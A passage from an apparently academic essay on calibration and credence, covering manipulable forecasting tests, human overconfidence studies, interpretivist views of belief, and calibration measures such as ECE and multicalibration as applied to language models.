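Only 30% and 50% form a suitable pair. It rained on 10 days after forecasts of 30%, two more than the range allows, and on 4 days after forecasts of 50%, four fewer than the range requires. Since the first error is half the size of the second, she announces 30% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3.

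The adversary now gains nothing by choosing either rain or dry weather. If it rains, a forecast of 30% makes the excess worse and a forecast of 50% reduces the shortfall. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The excess is half as large as the shortfall, but the forecaster is twice as likely to draw 30%, so the expected harm and benefit cancel exactly when we weight each change by the size of the error it affects. Some error from chance remains, but its average shrinks as the number of days grows.

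In the long run, the average gap between her forecasts and the frequencies is at most half the width of a range, which is ten percentage points with five ranges and half a point with 100. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that any error beyond this limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days, so making that excess ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many days. The paper also proves that no procedure can guarantee a faster rate in this game.

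With narrow ranges, she needs very little secrecy because she only randomises between two almost identical numbers. Foster describes this as hiding the last digit of the forecast. Gupta and Ramdas show that she wouldn't need to randomise at all if she could announce a narrow interval, such as 30 to 32%, and the judges counted whichever end was closer to what happened.

The forecaster's announcements would look excellent on a calibration chart, even though she uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" rather than forecasting, because she chooses each number to offset her past errors and predicts nothing about tomorrow. She may have credences about the rain, but the numbers she announces don't express them. If she draws 30% today, she knows she could just as well have drawn 50% from the same record, and she has no reason to prefer a bet on rain at one set of odds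 to the other.

The procedure even conflicts with the norms for credences. Oakes reports Dawid's observation that a forecaster can't adjust her predictions to correct for past miscalibration without giving up coherence. A coherent Bayesian has already taken her record into account, along with everything else she knows. If her credence in rain is still 0.6 and she announces 40% to improve her calibration, she isn't announcing her credence.

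Other people could still act on the know-nothing forecaster's numbers. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who takes out his umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%. This rule works in every city with calibrated forecasts, and a more timid traveller could use 20% instead. In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning that he couldn't have done better by always treating a forecast of 70%, say, as some other number. The result covers every decision with bounded gains and losses.

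Foster and Hart think calibration on yes-or-no questions is so easy to achieve that it should surprise nobody, and that this may help to explain why it is so common. For example, the news site FiveThirtyEight gave 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and 9% of them came true. Foster and Hart do not suggest that the site's forecasters deliberately balance their errors, and they point out that forecasters also face stronger tests such as the Brier score.

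### Stricter tests

Perhaps calibration is too simple a test. Suppose the weather keeps repeating two rainy days and then two dry ones. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But a tester who looked only at days that follow two dry ones would find that it rained on 100% of them, not 50%.

Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey calls an instruction to look at particular days a checking rule. A tester could apply many such rules at once, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can still pass. For any countable list of checking rules, including the list of every rule that a computer program could carry out, some randomised procedure is calibrated under all of them on every sequence.

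Sandroni then considered tests of any form, not only calibration tests, subject to two conditions, which Foster and Vohra summarise. The test must give its verdict after a fixed number of days, and an expert who announces the true probabilities must pass with high probability, whatever those probabilities are. If experts pass such a test 95% of the time, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with at least 95% probability, on any sequence. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If the adversary had to reveal the true probabilities, the forecaster could announce them and pass, so the theorem implies that she also has a randomised strategy for passing without knowing them.

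*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers tests with no deadline, in which the tester can collect data indefinitely and reject the forecaster at any point. The test must still be unlikely to reject a real expert, and it may use only the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. An ignorant forecaster who knows such a test can pass it with almost the same probability as an expert.

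They illustrate the idea with a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass by announcing 100% whenever her average is too low, 0% whenever it is too high and 50% when it is exactly right. These numbers are absurd as weather forecasts, but they keep pulling her average back towards the frequency of rain. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extended the result to tests whose outcome is settled only by the whole infinite record, provided they satisfy a mathematical condition that only rather exotic tests violate.

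Each way around these theorems drops one of their conditions. For example, the tester can require a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history of the weather. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct such a test that real experts pass and ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass. Such tests take into account what the theory would have predicted in situations that never came about, so a forecaster can't succeed by adjusting her forecasts to improve her record as she goes along.

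Another way to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing is to limit her computing power. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers, and the security of many encryption systems depends on that being infeasible. The general theorems prove that procedures for passing exist, but these can be far more complicated than the tests themselves.

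The tester can also compare forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein found a test that identifies which of two forecasters is informed, provided that one of them is. Proper scoring rules are good for such comparisons but can't certify a single forecaster, because the best possible score depends on how predictable the weather is. If rain in the town were like the toss of a biased coin, with a 30% chance each day regardless of season or wind, the table's Brier score of 0.21 would be the best anyone could expect. The table's lack of resolution counts against it only because we know that somebody else can do better.

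### Answers without feedback

The forecaster who knows nothing has to learn the outcome after every forecast, but most tests of language models don't provide this feedback. A model with fixed weights answers thousands of questions, and nobody tells it which answers were right until the test is over, if at all.

Foster's procedure loses its guarantee without feedback. Suppose the forecaster with the 100-day record above stops hearing about the weather. Her record no longer changes, so she keeps choosing at random between 30%, which she announces two thirds of the time, and 50%. If it rains on 80% of the following days, it will rain about 80% of the time after either forecast, and her average gap will be about 43 points. The best she can hope for is rain on 30% of days, which still leaves a gap of about 7 points. Good calibration on a long list of new questions answered without feedback therefore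 can't come from this kind of record-keeping during the test.

Fixed weights also make a model more like the expert who hands over a complete theory, because researchers can ask it about situations that never arise, or restart it and ask the same questions in a different order. The theorem about future-independent tests doesn't guarantee that an ignorant forecaster can pass this sort of questioning. The practical benefit may be small, though, because Foster and Vohra warn that some tests that catch ignorant forecasters can take an extremely long time.

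Some tests do include feedback. If the prompt contains earlier questions and their correct answers, the model can in principle adjust to its record within the test. Developers also supply feedback, more slowly, when they change a model after each round of results.

Training matters more than either of these. A model's weights are fixed during the test because training is over, but training compared predicted text with actual text an enormous number of times. The rain table also comes from past outcomes, and it stays calibrated without feedback as long as rain frequencies don't change. The absence of feedback during a test therefore rules out the forecaster who knows nothing as an explanation of the model's calibration, but not the table.

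### Questions without a row

A table has a different weakness. It can't be used to answer a question for which it has no row. The rain table has no row for who directed *Fight Club*, and adding rows would help only up to a point. A rain table with a row for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about the day, such as whether the pressure is falling, would need 1,048,576 rows. Collecting 100 days of observations for each row would take about 287,000 years. The questions people ask a language model vary in far more than 20 ways.

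But calibration doesn't require a separate row for each question. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy quiz questions correctly and 50% of hard ones, and a quiz contains equal numbers of both. A program that attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer will be calibrated, even on new questions. The program is a table with one row for all questions. Its Brier score is 0.21 and its resolution is zero.

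A better program would identify the easy questions and attach 90% to those answers and 50% to the rest. It would also be calibrated, with a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.17. If the mix of questions changed so that all of them were hard, the single-row program would be 20 points too confident, while the better one would still be calibrated.

So new questions are a problem for a table mainly because it can't distinguish between them. If a model's confidence is both calibrated and high in resolution on unseen questions, something in the model must distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. This is much better evidence than calibration alone, because neither the rain table nor the forecaster who knows nothing could achieve both.

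Calibration and resolution on new questions still don't show that the model has credences. The thermometer also had resolution, and a program could use a very simple cue, attaching 90% to answers about famous films and 50% to answers about obscure ones. If models usually know more about famous films, this two-row table will be calibrated and have some resolution on films that were never in any test. But the program registers only that the film is famous and has no degree of confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

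Researchers can check for such cues by comparing questions that match on them. If a model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones among equally famous films, fame doesn't explain its resolution. Each cue they rule out this way makes it less likely that a short table could have done as well, and so raises the likelihood ratio in favour of credences. How far the ratio can rise depends on what a system without credences can learn from data when it isn't limited to a table with a few rows.

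## People who are overconfident

The relabelled thermometer and the rain table are calibrated but have no credences. To find out whether credence requires calibration, we need a subject who has credences but is badly calibrated. Psychologists have found many candidates by asking people questions and comparing how sure they are of their answers with how often they are right.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

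Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three things researchers have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that concerns calibration. A driver who wrongly thinks she is better than most other drivers has overplaced herself, but we can't infer from this whether 90% of the claims she makes with 90% confidence are true.

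The most popular experiment mixes overprecision with overestimation. People answer a question and then say how likely their answer is to be right. If they say 90% too often, they are too sure of their beliefs and also overrate their performance. Researchers who want to study overprecision more directly usually ask for a range instead, such as one that has a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that these 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

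### Students, economists and weather forecasters

In the classic 1969 study of ranges, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School about quantities they didn't know. For each quantity, a student gave three values that the truth had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, plus a very low and a very high value. Half of the true values should have fallen between the 25% and 75% marks. But twice as many fell outside as inside, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025).

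*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the results for four groups of students, who received different instructions. The students' very low and very high values were much worse. A "surprise" is a true value outside the range between a student's very low and very high values.

| Extreme values the students gave | Surprises if calibrated | Actual surprises |
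|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% marks | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% marks | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No exact figure | 38% |

One group of students gave ranges that should have missed the true value once in 500 cases, but the ranges missed it in two cases out of five. Alpert and Raiffa then tried to train new groups by giving them ten questions, explaining the results, urging them to widen their ranges and giving them ten more questions. The share of true values outside their ranges fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in another, but it would have been 2% for a calibrated student.

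Better information doesn't always reduce overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study by Brown in which people predicted figures such as the consumer price index with several years of past values available to them. On 11 of the 14 questions, the range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value, but across all 14, 42% of the true values fell outside the ranges people gave.

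Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. Roughly a fifth of the answers that people called certain were wrong. The participants trusted their ratings enough to stake money on them.

Experts can be badly calibrated too. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to divide their probability among ranges for figures such as next year's growth. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time. According to a summary in *Study Results from University of California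 Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024), they did not lean towards good news, so the problem was overprecision rather than optimism. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because many economists forecast the same figure and one unexpected recession can make most of them wrong at once.

Their overconfidence also depends on how far ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) divides the squared errors in the same survey by the variance that the economists' probabilities imply. The ratio should average 1. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between 2 and 4, although the estimates for inflation were too imprecise to rule out 1. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below 1, so the economists were, if anything, less sure than they should have been.

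Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for ranges for the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, ranges that should have missed 25% of the true temperatures missed 27% and 21%, and ranges that should have contained half of them contained 45% and 54%. Forecasters give probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, which may partly explain their success. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lichtenstein and colleagues also report a study by Staël von Holstein in which participants forecast temperature and rainfall, and 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. The economists in the survey also receive regular feedback.

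### From overconfidence to the necessity question

These results suggest a short argument. People are often badly calibrated, and people have credences, so a subject can have credences without being calibrated.

The students' confidence played some of the roles that credences play, which counts against the reply that they had no credences about the quantities in the quiz and made up numbers because a researcher asked for them. Fischhoff and colleagues' participants were willing to bet on the basis of their confidence. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* links excessive certainty to greater surprise when expectations turn out wrong, and cites research in which managers who underestimated the volatility of their firm's future took on too much debt. Several studies in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review also found that people gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from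 the truth, so they had some sense of how much they knew, even though their ranges were too narrow overall.

When we criticise these people as overconfident, we also presuppose that they have credences. Calling an economist overconfident means that she has a degree of confidence and that it is too high. We wouldn't call a thermometer overconfident because a clinic had mistakenly printed 80% on it instead of 30%, since the thermometer has no degree of confidence.

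However, this point can't show that a language model has credences. Engineers call a model overconfident when its probabilities are higher than its accuracy, and they can measure that gap in a system that has no degrees of confidence. The word "overconfident" presupposes a credence only when we use it as we do for the economist.

If calibration isn't necessary for credence, a model that fails a calibration test might still have credences, but the failure can be evidence against them. In the earlier example, 60% of systems with credences would pass a test and 50% of those without would pass, so 40% of the first group and 50% of the second would fail. Someone who thought it 30% likely that a model had credences should then move to about 26% after a failure. If only 10% of systems without credences would pass, the same person should move to 16%. A failure is weaker evidence the more often subjects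 with credences fail such tests, and the human data suggest that they fail often.

### Tricky questions

Some psychologists think that people are better calibrated than these studies suggest, and that part of the overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) explains how this could happen. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If she remembers both populations, she can answer directly and be certain. Otherwise she looks for a clue, such as whether only one of the cities has a football team in the top division. Among pairs of large West German cities that differed in this way in 1988/89, the city with the team was bigger 91% of the time. If she has learned this from experience, she will choose the city with the team and be 91% confident.

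She will be calibrated if the researcher draws the pairs at random. But suppose he starts with 100 such pairs and wants a challenging quiz, so he keeps all nine pairs in which the city with the team is smaller and only 21 of the other 91. She gets 21 of 30 questions right, which is 70%, while her confidence is still 91%. She looks 21 points overconfident, although she is using her clue correctly.

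The psychologists Juslin and Björkman made similar arguments. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration and the coherence of subjective probability judgments* reports that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

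Moore and Healy show that even an ideally rational person can seem overconfident on a hard quiz. Suppose she expects to get five questions out of ten right, based on earlier quizzes. After this quiz, she has a rough feeling that she got three. The feeling is unreliable, so she should settle on a number between the two, perhaps four. If she did get three, she has overestimated her score, but only because the quiz was harder than she had reason to expect. If the quiz were easier than she had reason to expect, she would underestimate her score.

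The wording of the question also matters. Gigerenzer and colleagues predict that people will express different levels of confidence when asked how sure they are of each answer than when asked how many of their last 50 answers were right, because the second question makes them think of their scores on similar quizzes. They report two experiments that support their theory. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 50 answers should expect 40 to be right. If she says 30, her credences are incoherent, and a researcher who asked only one question would get an incomplete picture of her confidence.

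The choice of questions can't easily explain the economists' results, because nobody picked the growth rate as a trick question. The survey covers the same few figures every quarter.

But this explanation matters for language models, because some benchmarks include only questions that earlier models got wrong, like the quiz with all nine exceptions. A model could look badly overconfident on such a benchmark and still be calibrated on the questions people normally ask it. Before we treat miscalibration as a fact about the model, we need to know how the questions were chosen.

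### Noisy reports

A second explanation is random error in the numbers people report. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued that this error can make people look overconfident even when their underlying judgments are calibrated.

A small simulation shows how this works. Imagine a person with perfectly calibrated credences in 4,000 claims. Her credence is 50% for 1,600 of them, 30% for 800, 70% for 800, 10% for 400 and 90% for 400. She reports on a scale with only these five numbers. Half the time she reports her credence correctly, a quarter of the time she reports the next number up, and a quarter of the time the next number down. At the ends of the scale, where there is no next number, she reports her credence correctly instead. On average, the simulation gives these results:

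| Report | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| 30% | 900 | 330 | 37% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| 70% | 900 | 570 | 63% |
| 90% | 500 | 410 | 82% |

Her reports are too extreme at both ends, so she looks overconfident. This is because her credence is only 70% in 200 of the 500 claims she reports at 90%. If we sort the claims by her credence instead, she looks underconfident, because the claims in which her credence is 90% are true 90% of the time but her reports for them average 85%. Her credences are not at fault in either case.

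We can check for this kind of error by asking her again about the 500 claims she reported at 90%, supposing she has forgotten her first answers. Her new reports will average 79%, because the random errors that pushed some claims up to 90% mostly won't recur. A person who was simply too confident, with no random error in her reports, would say 90% again.

The check is hard to run on people because they remember what they said. It is easy to run on a language model because a researcher can start a new conversation each time. Running it also helps address Keeling and Street's worry that a model's stated confidence is one random draw from several. If a model's average over many draws is calibrated but single draws aren't, the fault is in the reports. If the average is miscalibrated too, random error in the reports doesn't explain it, although the choice of questions still might.

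Random error is unlikely to explain the results for ranges. Suppose the business students always had the right 98% range in mind, but reported half of their ranges at half the proper width and the rest at double. If their uncertainty followed a bell curve, the narrow ranges would contain the truth about 75% of the time and the wide ones almost always. The truth would then fall outside about 12% of their ranges overall, but it actually fell outside 46%.

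Bets provide a little more evidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pitz asked six people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three ranges they considered equally likely. A few days later, they chose among bets on those ranges. If their middle ranges had been narrower than their real opinions justified, they should have preferred to bet on the outer ones, but they strongly preferred the middle. This suggests that they were even more overconfident than their reported ranges implied, though six people are too few to settle the question.

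On the other hand, Soll, Palley and colleagues find in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to include this in the probabilities they state. Perhaps some of the students had doubts that their stated probabilities didn't reflect. Asking them again would not remove this error, because it would not be random.

The argument against necessity still holds despite this dispute, because it doesn't depend on people being as badly calibrated as the early studies suggested. It requires only one person with credences whose real degrees of confidence don't match the frequencies, and it would be astonishing if all the economists who said they were certain and were wrong had secretly been less sure. Moore (2026) extends the comparison to machines in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, which sets out a study in which people and LLMs each give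 a whole probability distribution and count as overprecise if it is narrower than the true one.

### Could someone be wrong about everything?

The best case for a link between calibration and credence comes from philosophers who think that beliefs are whatever best makes sense of a subject. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. The most relevant of Lewis's principles are that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his actions reasonable, and that they should themselves be reasonable to have, given his life and evidence. Donald Davidson makes the stronger demand that we can understand someone as mistaken only against a background of mostly true beliefs, because otherwise we can't tell what the beliefs are about.

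On this view, a person can be overconfident about rivers and growth rates, but perhaps nobody could be badly miscalibrated about everything. Suppose that when Ann says she is 90% sure of a claim, it is true only 10% of the time, whether it concerns the weather, her breakfast or the way home. When she says 10%, the claim is true 90% of the time. If she uses each number half the time, her Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. But she has excellent resolution, and swapping her two numbers would lower her score to 0.09.

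An interpreter would first suspect that Ann uses the numbers the wrong way round, and her behaviour can confirm this. If she leaves her umbrella at home when she says "90% chance of rain" and takes it when she says "10%", we should conclude that by "90%" she means 10%, and that her credences are well calibrated.

Suppose instead that she acts on the numbers as we would. She loses 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet. Over 200 days, half with each forecast, she carries the umbrella on the 100 days when she says 90% and loses 100 units, though it rains on only ten of those days. She leaves it at home on the other 100 days, gets wet on 90 of them, and loses 450 units. Her total loss is 550 units, compared with 200 if she had always carried the umbrella and 500 if she had never carried it.

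The interpreter could try to interpret Ann as rational by saying that she knows when it will rain and likes getting wet. But she would also have to like missing trains, eating spoiled food and losing her way. If Ann sees black clouds and becomes confident of sunshine, her confidence also doesn't respond to evidence in the usual way. At some point it stops being helpful to say that she has a credence in rain, and an interpretivist will conclude that she doesn't have one. Philosophers who define credences by their functional role may agree, since responding to evidence is part of that role.

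Ann's case supports only a weak requirement, which the people in the experiments easily meet. The business students gave poor ranges for obscure quantities, but they presumably found their classrooms, recognised their friends and knew what the questions meant. These ordinary successes give an interpreter plenty of reason to attribute credences to them, including inaccurate ones. The economists were slightly underconfident about the near future.

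To attribute credences, an interpreter needs a subject whose confidence varies with the evidence and whose actions vary with that confidence, so the weak requirement isn't really about calibration either. The rain table is calibrated, but its number never changes, so attributing a credence to it explains nothing. A subject that meets both conditions tends to have resolution and rough calibration in a normal environment, which is why gross failures make us suspicious.

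In an abnormal environment, a person might be grossly miscalibrated and still have credences. Suppose that, overnight and without her knowledge, someone moves a sensible woman to a stage set where nine out of ten objects are fakes. She is 90% sure that this is a tree and that is a bakery, and she is right about 10% of the time. She still has credences. They are reasonable given her evidence, which is what Lewis requires, and she has enough true beliefs from her old life to satisfy Davidson. If she had always lived there, Davidson would probably say that her word "tree" means the fake trees around her, so most of what she says is true.

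A language model that was badly miscalibrated on one benchmark would therefore be like the business students, not like Ann. It would be like Ann only if its confidence were wildly wrong on both easy and hard questions, in every subject, and no simple relabelling made sense of it. When researchers find that post-training has made a model overconfident, the miscalibration is usually much milder than that.

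### Having credences and having good ones

People can have poor credences, just as they can have false beliefs. Calibration may be a standard that credences ought to meet rather than a condition for having them.

Bas van Fraassen defended a standard of this kind in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability* (1983). A credence of 0.7 in rain can't be true or false, so he suggested that calibration vindicates credences as truth vindicates beliefs. He used this idea to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose the person in the earlier example has a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain on each of 100 days. To be calibrated about both, she would need 75 wet days and 30 dry ones, which makes 105. No possible weather would make her calibrated about both, so we can criticise her credences before we know what happens.

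James Joyce objected in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) that calibration is the wrong goal, because a person can become better calibrated by moving further from the truth. For example, if the blunt weather forecaster copied the rain table, he would become perfectly calibrated but his Brier score would get worse. Joyce proposed that credences should aim instead at accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, and derived the laws of probability from that goal. Teddy Seidenfeld also objected that scoring forecasters on calibration alone can reward them for misreporting what they think.

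Joyce's objection seems right to us, but it doesn't make calibration irrelevant, since the Brier score includes a calibration term. More importantly, van Fraassen and Joyce both grade credences that they assume a subject already has. A mislabelled thermometer is arational, in Hofweber and colleagues' sense, so it can't fall short of the standard as the economists do.

Rationality alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. The coherent Bayesian in Dawid's 1982 theorem is certain that she will be calibrated, but she can turn out not to be. Let p be her credence each morning that it will rain that day, given all the weather so far, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem says that she assigns probability 1 to the average of y − p approaching zero as the days go on. The same holds for an endless series of days that she selects by a rule using earlier information, such as the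 days on which p was about 0.7.

The proof uses the fact that p is her own credence. Each morning she expects y − p to be zero on average, whatever has happened before, so in her view the errors on different days are uncorrelated and tend to cancel out. The variance of the average error over n days is at most 1/(4n). After 100 days she therefore expects a typical gap of no more than five percentage points, and after 10,000 days no more than half a point. But these expectations come from her own credences, which may be wrong about the climate.

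The theorem also requires her to learn the outcomes as she goes. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider the case where she doesn't, using events she regards as interchangeable, so that their order makes no difference to her. Without feedback, she expects to be well calibrated on such a set only if she also regards the events as independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one would not change her credence in another.

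A person can have coherent credences and still know in advance that her forecasts will be miscalibrated. Suppose she knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, thinks each is equally likely, and has to forecast 1,000 tosses without seeing any of them. Her credence in heads should be 50% for every toss. But she is certain that the coin will land heads either every time or never, so she is also certain that her forecasts will be 50 percentage points away from the frequency. If she could see the first toss, she would give heads 100% or 0% from then on and make no more errors.

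Language models usually answer test questions without learning the results, and questions on one subject often resemble tosses of the trick coin. A model may get most questions about medieval trade wrong if its training text on the subject was unreliable, and most of them right if the text was reliable. If the model has coherent credences but can't tell whether the text was reliable, it should have middling confidence in all these answers. It would then be overconfident or underconfident on the whole subject, but this would not show that its credences were irrational, let alone that it had none.

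## One classifier scored by several calibration measures

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, usually with a probability. Suppose one gives each of 100 quiz answers a 70% chance of being right. Half the answers are about geography and half about medicine. If 70 of them are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 45 of the geography answers are right and only 25 of the medical ones, its confidence is 20 points too low in geography and 20 points too high in medicine. Whether this classifier counts as calibrated depends on the measure, and some measures provide better evidence about credence than others.

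### Calibration within groups

Like the rain table, this classifier has no resolution, but one with some resolution can also be miscalibrated within subjects. Suppose a second one gives 80% to half of the answers in each subject and 60% to the other half, with these results:

| Confidence | Geography answers right | Medical answers right | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 40 of 50 |
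| 60% | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 30 of 50 |

The second classifier is also perfectly calibrated overall, and the answers it rates higher are right more often. But within each subject, every figure is still 20 points off. The errors cancel only because the quiz has the same number of questions from each subject.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) treat errors of this kind as a problem of fairness. They consider calibration within a few large groups insufficient, because a lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be calibrated within the community but unfair to its most reliable members. Their stronger standard, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within every group in a given collection. The groups can overlap,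 so a collection might include geography questions, questions about Africa and questions with one-word answers.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor from known outcomes by repeatedly correcting its predictions for groups on which it is miscalibrated. This amounts to putting a separate strip of tape on the clinic's thermometer for each group of patients, so good calibration within the corrected groups is no better evidence of credences than the thermometer's calibration was.

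### Expected calibration error and its bins

The most common measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each probability p that the forecaster uses, we take the gap between p and how often the claims given that probability were true. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by how often the forecaster used each p:

ECE = sum over all p of (share of forecasts at p) × |frequency at p − p|

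The first classifier has an ECE of 0 over the whole quiz and 0.2 within each subject.

The ECE can change abruptly when the forecasts barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common cases, one always false and the other always true. A predictor that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0, but if it gives 0.49 to the false one and 0.51 to the true one, its ECE is 0.49.

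The second predictor's outputs are useful because they separate the cases perfectly, so an onlooker could replace them with 0 and 1. Its Brier score is also slightly better, at 0.240 instead of 0.250. But people who act on 0.49 and 0.51 will do almost exactly what they would have done on 0.5, so it is odd to call the first predictor perfectly calibrated and the second terribly calibrated.

Language models make this problem worse because their probabilities have many decimal places. If every forecast in a test is a different number, the frequency of true claims at each number is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of true claims in it. The result can depend heavily on the bins. Suppose a model gives 0.49 to a false claim and 0.51 to a true one. With ten equal bins, the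 two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a boundary and the binned ECE is 0.49. With eleven, they share the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0.

Binning can bias the measured error in either direction. A wide bin can hide errors. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin from 60 to 80% are 62% and come true 78% of the time, while the other half are 78% and come true 62% of the time. The average forecast and the share that come true are both 70%, so the bin seems perfectly calibrated. A bin with few forecasts exaggerates the error, because chance alone produces a gap between forecasts and outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50%, this gap averages about 12 points in a bin of ten forecasts and 1.3 points in a bin of 1,000.

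Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models seemed better calibrated. So when two models have similar ECEs, the lower ECE may reflect the choice of bins rather than a real difference in calibration.

### Smooth calibration error

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes the ECE and the smooth calibration error, an alternative that changes less abruptly when forecasts shift, as versions of one definition. Each possible forecast gets a weight between −1 and 1, and every error (the outcome minus the forecast) is multiplied by the weight for that forecast. Both measures are the largest average of these products that the allowed weights can produce. The ECE allows any weights in that range, so the largest average comes from putting 1 on forecasts that are too low and −1 on those that are too high. For the smooth calibration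 error, the weights of two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do.

In the two-case example, the errors are −0.49 for the false case and +0.49 for the true one. An unrestricted auditor assigns a weight of −1 to the forecast of 0.49 and 1 to the forecast of 0.51, which gives an average of 0.49. Under the smooth rule, the two weights can differ by only 0.02, so the highest average she can get is half of 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.005. The two measures agree on the first classifier's medical answers, where both are 0.2 because all the forecasts are the same and only one weight is needed.

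*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) interprets a forecaster's predictions as describing an imaginary world in which the claims she calls 70% likely come true 70% of the time. An auditor tries to tell that world from the real one, and each calibration measure allows the auditor a different set of tests.

The smooth measure seems better suited to credences. Few people's confidence is exact enough for the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 to affect what they do, so such a small difference shouldn't decide whether their credences are well calibrated. The smooth measure doesn't reflect that the 0.49 and 0.51 separate true from false, but we can recover that information by reporting resolution or a proper scoring rule alongside it.

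### Several possible answers

*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three standards of calibration for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. Top-answer calibration, which machine learning researchers call confidence calibration, applies only to the outcome with the highest probability. Class-wise calibration applies to each outcome separately, for example to snow on all the days with a 30% chance of it. Full calibration requires that, across all forecasts that give the same set of probabilities, the outcomes occur in those proportions.

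A forecaster can meet the top-answer standard even if her other probabilities are wrong. Suppose she forecasts 60% rain, 30% snow and 10% dry weather on each of ten days, and it rains on six, snows on one and stays dry on three. Her top answer, rain, is perfectly calibrated, but her probabilities for snow and dry weather are swapped.

Silva Filho and colleagues also construct a rarer case in which class-wise calibration is perfect but the top answer is miscalibrated. With weather as the outcome, it looks like this:

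| Days | Forecast of rain, snow, dry | Days of rain, snow, dry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30%, 30%, 40% | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 40%, 60%, 0% | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 30%, 60%, 10% | 2, 7, 1 |

On the 20 days when the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on six, and every other probability given to a single outcome also matches how often that outcome occurred. But none of the four full forecasts matches the frequencies of the outcomes on the ten days it was given. On the 20 days when the most likely outcome had a probability of 40%, that outcome occurred only seven times (35%).

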